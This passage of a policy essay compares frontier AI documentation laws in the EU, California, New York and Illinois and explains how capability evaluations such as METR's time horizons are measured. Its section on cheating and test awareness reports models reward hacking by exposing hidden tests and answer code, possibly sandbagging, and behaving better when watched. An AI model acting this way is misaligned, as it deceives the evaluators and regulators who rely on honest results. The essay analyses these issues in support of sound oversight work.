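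Those documents come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which turns the article's general duties into ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but a company that declines to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

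The framework covers the developer's whole approach. The developer defines tiers of systemic risk and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It explains what triggers quick tests during development, such as training compute reaching a certain amount. It states who in the company is responsible, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in a decision to proceed. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the developer must state its assumptions.

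That estimate may be the most valuable part of the framework for a regulator who wants to prepare. But it comes from an interested party, and developers often fail to predict such things, so officials should probably treat it as a reason to ask questions rather than as a reliable date.

The model report usually covers a single model. It contains:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, and how people use it, including to build or supervise other models
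- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, with safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using one
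- the techniques the developer intends to use on the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ in capability
- developments that change the wider picture, such as a much more efficient training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow

The random samples are a small requirement that greatly helps officials interpret test scores. If a model scores 30% on a test of laboratory knowledge, it may have been unable to answer the other questions, it may have refused to, or the testing software may have crashed. An official who reads the exchanges can often tell which. Because the selection is random, the developer can't pick the five that look best. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

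The timetable is less helpful to officials. If a developer plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027, it must have approved its framework by 15 February and give the AI Office access within five business days of the approval. The model report is due only by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, on 22 March, as long as the developer supplies its justification and any changes to the wider picture without delay. The AI Office may therefore start reading the test results three weeks after the public starts using the model, whereas Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted officials to be informed well before a release.

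After release, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must update reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for instance, nothing has changed or a better model is less than a month away. Each update includes a log of what changed and why. The AI Office receives everything unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The developer must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

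Samwald and colleagues say developers must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. Because the 10-year period starts at release, the rule gives no obvious end date for a model the company only uses in-house.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It is therefore too early to judge from experience whether the AI Office can make good use of what it receives.

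### California's framework and transparency report

California requires less documentation but makes developers publish more of it. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased weights, and handling of risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reason for the change.

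All this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It is the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that gradually worsened the mental health of a million users would fall outside the definition, although the EU's five types of systemic risk include risks to public health.

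SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each of the ten topics but does not set a required level of safety, so a developer could set its thresholds very high and still have a lawful framework. The developer must comply with what it has written, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These obligations give a company some reason to promise little. The main pressure to promise more comes from publication, which lets journalists, customers and rival companies compare frameworks.

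The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else they did to follow their framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch", which seems fair, particularly compared with the EU model report. California requires a summary of the results, while the EU requires the results themselves. California also requires developers to disclose outside evaluators' involvement but not their conclusions.

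The retention rule in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains these California duties, has a similar weakness. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but leaving an awkward result out of a summary does not necessarily count as redaction. The section contains no general duty to keep the underlying test records, so they may no longer exist when an investigator looks for them two years later.

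### New York and Illinois

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's less demanding SB 53. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the law's yearly independent audit as the main addition to what the other two states require.

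The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table below compares the documents the laws require, except incident reports.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |
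| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million yearly revenue | Over $500 million yearly revenue | Over $500 million yearly revenue |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Statement identifying the developer to the state | No | Yes | Yes, with a fee |
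| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The finer Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which lawmakers passed before the final version. The engrossed text delays the framework requirement until 2028 but does not delay transparency reports, so large developers may have to publish summaries of risk assessments in 2027, a year before they need the framework that governs those assessments. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

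CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. Any such consensus may be partly because a framework is the least controversial thing a legislature can require, since it leaves the hardest decisions to the company.

### Who has to write them

The EU and the states set different thresholds of training compute to decide who is covered. The EU's extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates, as PPC Land (2025) reports. The Commission can designate a model because of its test performance, its number of users or the tools it can operate, so a very capable model can be covered even if it was trained with less compute. The states' threshold is 10²⁶, ten times higher, and these laws give them no similar power to designate models. California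 also counts any later training a developer does on an earlier model, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages.

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how these requirements apply. The first trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If it sells in the EU, it must provide a framework and a model report there, but California requires neither document. The second uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $100 million a year. In California it must publish the basic transparency report, with its contact details and the model's languages, but doesn't have to publish anything about catastrophic risk. The third trains the same model but earns $2 billion a year, so it must produce every document in this section that applies to its models.

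The second company is the troubling case because its model is just as dangerous as the third company's. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell could train frontier models for years without counting as large. The EU deals with size differently. Samwald and colleagues let small and medium-sized companies include less detail in their model reports, but still require them to write the reports.

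California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) emphasises the opposite mistake, setting a threshold so broad that fairly harmless models face unnecessary regulation. No fixed number can avoid both mistakes for long, so California requires a yearly review of its definitions.

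### Test results and safety cases

A developer can comply with SB 53 by reporting what it tested and what it found. A safety case, which goes further, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The UK has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people.

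Suppose a developer finds that novices using its model do no better at planning the production of a dangerous virus than novices with only a search engine. In a list of test results, that is a reassuring line and the matter ends there. In a safety case it is evidence for the claim that the model is safe to release, and the developer has to defend every step in between:

1. The test included the steps at which novices usually fail.
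2. The testers brought out the model's full ability, with the tools that real users would have.
3. The model was not deliberately underperforming.
4. Users could not make it much more capable after release, for instance by training it further.
5. Any remaining risk is acceptable given how many people will use the model.

If one step is wrong, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the test result is accurate. Laying out the argument in steps lets a regulator see which ones to question. An official who knows little about virology can still ask how the developer established step 4.

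Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause one. For much more powerful systems, it might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. The virus example is an argument from inability. This kind is the simplest to make, but it becomes harder to sustain as models improve. When it no longer holds, developers have to show that their safeguards work against determined people, or that a capable model will behave well when nobody is checking. Evidence for either claim is much harder to collect.

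The EU model report comes fairly close to a safety case, because the developer has to justify its decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. California's transparency report does not, because the developer does not have to connect the results it reports to the decision to release.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would move the safety case from release to training, which makes sense now that models still in testing have caused harm outside the company. It would also be harder to write, because the developer would be arguing about an unfinished model, using tests of partly trained versions, forecasts of what further training will add, and evidence that the model can't get out in the meantime. Someone outside the company would also need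 the power to reject a poor argument, since otherwise the developer would be approving its own training run.

Developers can treat even a compulsory safety case as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had treated the exercise as paperwork. AI developers would be at least as tempted to do this, with a release date approaching and competitors close behind. The EU's requirement that developers state what would invalidate their justification is a partial remedy, because it makes them consider how they could be wrong.

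### Comparing a system card with the law

Anthropic voluntarily published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, before the final Code or SB 53 existed. The table compares the card with what the EU and California would now require for a similar release, to show how much these laws add.

| Legal item | In the system card? | Who would receive the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results (California) | Yes, for weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks | – |
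| Involvement of outside evaluators (California) | Yes, including government institutes | – |
| Restrictions on use (California) | Yes, through the company's usage policy | – |
| Sources of training data (EU) | In general terms | The AI Office, on request |
| Training compute and number of parameters (EU) | No | The AI Office, on request |
| Random samples from each relevant test (EU) | No, only selected examples | The AI Office, in the model report |
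| Development plans for the next six months (EU) | No | The AI Office, in the model report |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (California) | No | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

Anthropic's voluntary document already met most of California's substantive requirements, and a few lines of practical detail could meet the rest. SB 53 therefore changed little for Anthropic on the day of release. The law matters more for developers that would rather publish nothing, or that stop publishing when the news is bad. The EU also requires developers to disclose facts that Anthropic had kept to itself, nearly all of them to officials rather than the public.

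In one respect, the card went beyond what California now requires. It reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Under SB 53, Anthropic could have disclosed Apollo's involvement and left out the advice, provided that the summary as a whole was not misleading. A company that aims only for the legal minimum could therefore publish less than Anthropic did before the law existed.

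### Cost, trade secrets and dangerous detail

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, includes the RAISE Act in a list of the worst kinds of AI legislation and warns of "mountains of paperwork". Another analysis for the California State Assembly lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents of SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

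The cost of writing these documents is a weak objection for the largest developers. It is small compared with the cost of training a model, and most of these companies published frameworks and system cards before they were required to. Duplication is a stronger objection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as largely harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are accurate, because the main documents are nearly identical but the registration, audit and format rules differ. A well-organised company can probably manage these differences. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53 in one document, although a framework is easier to share between regulators than a set of deadlines.

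Congress could remove some of the duplication. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would apply the states' approach nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. Whether this would be an improvement depends on whether the federal version kept the documentation requirements as well as the override.

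Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A competitor could learn a lot from a developer's choice of training data or its plans for the next six months, and a company that expects to lose its secrets will write as vaguely as the law allows. Disclosing some details is also dangerous. A full account of a biology test might include the instructions the developer is trying to keep from the public, and a frank description of where a safeguard fails would help people get around it.

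California lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. The EU relies more on tiered access. The AI Office gets the full model report, downstream providers get what they need to build products, and the public gets a summary. European law requires officials to maintain confidentiality, and the Code lets developers send the report through a secure channel.

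Tiered access seems clearly better for scrutiny, since a trained official can read the sensitive parts and object to them. But like the supervisors Wills proposes, the AI Office becomes a target for hackers, and the public has to trust its judgement about documents they can't see. If nobody outside the company reads the redacted parts, though, the company alone decides what outsiders may know. Under SB 53, no official routinely sees the unredacted framework or transparency report, so the state would have to suspect a problem before looking for evidence. Illinois will let its auditors read the unredacted versions from 2028, although under the engrossed bill the developer can still redact the auditors' report before the state receives it.

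## How capabilities are measured and tracked over time

Much of the information a regulator wants from a model report or system card comes from capability evaluations, which test whether and how reliably a model can do a given kind of task. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers obtained it, because the same model can score far higher or lower depending on the tools it has, how long it may work and what counts as success.

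### One measurement from start to finish

Testers begin with a threat and turn it into an ability they can test. For example, METR, which has published an account of how it measures time horizons, gives priority to risks from AI acting autonomously, such as by taking over the work of AI researchers. That is too broad to test directly, so METR tests a narrower ability it would require, finishing long technical tasks without help.

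METR's test tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the answer. To measure how hard a task is, METR pays skilled people to do it as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours. These people have about five years' experience on average but, like new employees, are unfamiliar with the particular project. Someone who already knew it would probably be quicker.

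The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a harness, software that lets the model run commands, shows it the results and prompts it to continue. METR tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as a command the software can't read. It keeps the practice tasks separate from the test tasks because testers might otherwise tune the harness to the test.

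METR then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on time and tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least a week or two because the software breaks and some tasks need repair. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, correct the scores, and check that the model had enough tokens to finish.

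The testers also have to report how uncertain the result is. METR (2026) estimates this by randomly resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and recalculating the time horizon for each draw. The uncertainty interval is wide if the time horizon depends heavily on which tasks are drawn.

The next step is to compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which specified safeguards or duties begin to apply. The uncertainty interval matters as much as the central estimate in this comparison. In November 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a law had set a threshold of five hours, the estimate would have been well below it, but officials could not have ruled out that the model had crossed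 it.

Finally, the testers repeat the process with the next model. If they replace any tasks, they also have to test some older models on the new ones to keep the results comparable. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it retested models from 2023 onwards and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (METR, 2026). The combined series had the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days, which is some reassurance that the trend did not come from a particular choice of tasks.

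### When developers test, and why they need a margin

A developer that tests only a finished model may discover a dangerous ability months after the model acquired it. The EU Code of Practice therefore calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and for lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The developer chooses these points and must justify them in its framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computing power the model uses when it answers, or the tools it can operate.

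These triggers catch different changes. A developer that tests whenever training compute has doubled will notice abilities that the model picks up in training, but will miss an improvement that comes from connecting the finished model to a web browser. A trigger based on tools would catch that. A trigger based on time is useful because people keep finding better ways to use an unchanged model.

Between tests, a developer relies on an old result, so it has to act before the model reaches the threshold. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and the developer tests every six months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the developer has to add the safeguards at about 14 hours. METR's intervals also often extend to twice the central estimate. An estimate of 7 hours could therefore mean a true value of 14, so the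 developer should add the safeguards when its estimate reaches 7 hours.

The drawback of such a wide margin is that if the estimate of 7 hours was exactly right, the developer would be adding the safeguards ten months early. With monthly tests, it could wait until its estimate reached about 17 hours. A developer that wants a narrower margin can test more often, which seems a fair choice to give it.

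METR included a margin of this kind in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was released three months later, METR judged it to be the sort of small improvement it had allowed for.

A new model can be a large improvement on the last one. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Doubling every four months would have given less than 8. Some of that jump may be noise, but a margin based on the average trend would have been too small. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the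 end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In November, METR found that models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but Cotra's forecast still seems to have been too low, despite her inside knowledge.

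### The mathematics of the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon as a way of expressing what models can do in human terms. METR finds it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the probability of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

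When the task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

Claude Opus 4.5 provides a historical example. On METR's original set of tasks it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's creators, rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to work out the slope:

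1. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β · log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39.
2. 289 divided by 27 is 10.7, and log₂(10.7) is 3.42.
3. β is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41.

For an eight-hour task, *t* is 480 minutes and log₂(289/480) is −0.73. Multiplying by 0.41 gives −0.30, and the formula then gives a 43% chance of success, though newer models do much better. The same arithmetic gives the other values in the table. METR writes its formula with natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.58 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

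| Length of task | Calculated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. This gradual decline explains why the 50% horizon was more than ten times the 80% horizon. A company that wants to use a model's work without checking it should look at the 80% horizon or a stricter one. Even a 22% success rate might be enough for a criminal who can try repeatedly and recognise a success. The last row is the least reliable because METR had no tasks that long, so the figure is extrapolated from the curve.

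Repeated attempts also help less than a model's average success rate suggests. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so the number of attempts mattered only for the remaining third. The average over many tasks may therefore be a poor guide for an official worried about one particular task.

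People often misread the measure. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complains that readers overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and models usually finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person does in five hours, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work instead of running an automatic check. Naam estimates that the gap between benchmarks and the companies' own work is a factor of 33 to 41, at 80% success.

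The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better than the real ones. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR also tried several other reasonable curves, which for recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the results stayed within the original confidence intervals, but mainly because those intervals were very wide.

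### Running out of difficult tasks

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer measure their improvement. In January 2026, METR released its enlarged collection of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the collection as nearly saturated, and by May METR's website carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

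When few tasks are of the relevant length, a handful of results can substantially change the estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a small group of AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. It succeeded every time on one task that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Training on the tasks could have produced such results, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the successes were probably genuine.

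*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint about the results for 2025. Comparisons between models that year depended mostly on tasks of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 of them. Since the topics were public, a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the noise was real but the exponential growth was hard to dispute. That seems right for the period that METR could measure well, because a few favorable tasks could raise one model's score but would not easily produce a steady trend across many models and several years.

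Adding tasks narrows the interval around a model's estimated horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original collection and 2.3 times with the larger one. But long tasks are hard to add, because timing a 40-hour task once takes a skilled person a full week. METR also found that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. A rough correction would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

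METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who had earlier objected to treating test scores as a guide to AI's effects on society, welcomed the change. The new tasks make the measurements more relevant, because much of research consists of choices that no program can grade. They also make the measurements slower and more open to dispute, since people now have to decide what a good answer is. Two regulators using different judges could get different results from the same model.

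### Cheating and test awareness

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also worked out what would happen if it did not:

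| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, although the model and its behaviour are the same in every row. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, arises because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

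Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. Cheating does show that the model can find a weakness in a computer system, which may be what worries an official, so a test record should report cheating separately as well as apply a scoring rule to it. METR suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so the record should include that wording too.

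METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the level that OpenAI calls "Critical" for AI self-improvement. Its main measurement, the time horizon, had failed, so METR relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This was a reasonable judgement, but someone who saw only the conclusion would not have known how little the time horizon contributed to it.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model could hide an ability this way, or behave better while someone is watching, which would make good results ambiguous. METR found fairly open bad behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it could become more concerned if later models show much less of it, because they might have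 learned to avoid detection. It believes that no test before release can settle whether they have, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The effect of the harness

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much measured capability depends on elicitation. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

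Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize varied how much the model reasoned before acting as well, which produced 12 scores for one model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
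| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, although the settings' names suggest the opposite. A tester who tried only the low setting would have reported 17.5% and badly underestimated the model.

Mixing the two columns can also exaggerate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW had done so itself. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like increase was still very large, but it was eightfold instead of nearly thirteenfold.

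ARC Prize now publishes both results because they serve different purposes. A standard harness is best for comparing developers because it tests all their models under the same conditions. For a capability threshold, a regulator should generally want the highest score that a determined user could obtain, including with features built by the provider, since customers can use those. ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could write and run code, and the model built its own maze solver for one of the games. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Real users also have tools, so a safety test that leaves them out may mislead the regulator, even if it measures the model itself fairly.

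A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for later models to improve, so the benchmark can't track their progress under that harness. The score also doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize built the benchmark series to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, but says it is not claiming Astra has closed that gap. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

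### What a test record has to contain

These cases suggest a minimum record for any result that a regulator might later compare, recalculate or test again:

- **Model version:** the exact version, and which safeguards were active. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and a result for one may not hold for the other.
- **Elicitation:** the prompts, any extra training, and the approaches that the testers tried and abandoned. Without the last of these, a reader can't tell a thorough search from a first attempt.
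- **Budget:** the limits on tokens and time, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the total cost.
- **Harness:** its name and version, the tools it provides, and what it lets the model remember.
- **Tasks and scoring rule:** the version of the task collection, where the human times came from, what counts as success, and how the testers treat cheating.
- **Failed runs:** crashes, restarts, refusals and exclusions, with the reason for each. A tester who quietly repeats failed runs until they succeed will produce a score that is too high.
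- **Transcripts:** everything the model wrote and did, and everything the harness sent back.

Knowing the conditions of each test is enough to compare two results fairly. Repeating a test also requires the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. Changing the scoring requires the transcripts, because a list of passes and failures doesn't show which passes came from cheating.

METR's correction of March 2026 shows the value of keeping the underlying data. Its fitting program had a penalty that favoured small values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. When METR effectively removed the penalty, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. It could recalculate its estimates for old and new models without running any of them again. If it had kept only the published horizons, the old estimates would have stayed wrong, and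 new models would have looked weaker relative to old ones than they were.

METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders could also examine the mistake and the alternatives. One outsider, Gus Hamilton, fitted a different type of curve to the data, and METR included that type in its own comparison. A regulator with similar records from developers could check whether a result just below a threshold would stay below it under another reasonable method.

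Full transcripts are harder to share than scores. A transcript of a biology test may contain dangerous instructions, and if test questions become public, developers may train on them. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and when testing models that anyone can download, it uses only computing providers that agree not to keep its data. It is probably best to publish the scores and conditions and have the testers keep the transcripts where an official can read them. The five random samples that the EU Code requires from each test would help that official choose which transcripts to request, but they are too few to recalculate a score.

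### Whether tests are enough for a rule

*AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the Brussels think tank CFG, argues that frameworks that depend on capability tests, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are not sufficient to protect society, even if the tests are good. Researchers understand little of what happens inside a model, so they have to infer its abilities from its behaviour. A single lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but if it never lies, testers know only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations. They also don't know how many other abilities they failed to look for, and a larger model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

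Suppose a model answers honestly in all hundred situations that testers give it. Even if those situations were a random sample of everything people do with the model, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that it lies less than about 3% of the time. At a rate of 3%, it would still lie 300,000 times in ten million conversations. The situations are also not a random sample, because testers can include only those they have thought of.

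CFG's examples of surprises are fairly harmless. One is that ChatGPT gave a definition of "distribute" when users asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published a month after METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, reports a more worrying case. The same model scored three times as high when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness. The model had not changed, so it already had this ability when the low scores were published.

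Defenders of testing reply that a regulator can combine tests with the trend across earlier models, incident reports, evidence of how people use a model after release, and a safety margin. CFG largely agrees, since it wants governments to use several methods together, including liability rules and hardware controls. The UK's institute for testing AI has likewise said that evaluations alone aren't sufficient and that it will not declare any system "safe".

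People still disagree about how much a law should let a developer do because of a reassuring test. A test that finds a dangerous capability is strong evidence, so it makes a good trigger for new duties. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, and it gets weaker with time as people find better ways to use the model. A law can therefore add safeguards when a test finds a dangerous capability, and keep requiring monitoring and new tests when it doesn't. If a low score instead removes a model from supervision, CFG's objection applies in full, and developers also have a reason not to try very hard to elicit the model's capabilities.

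### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

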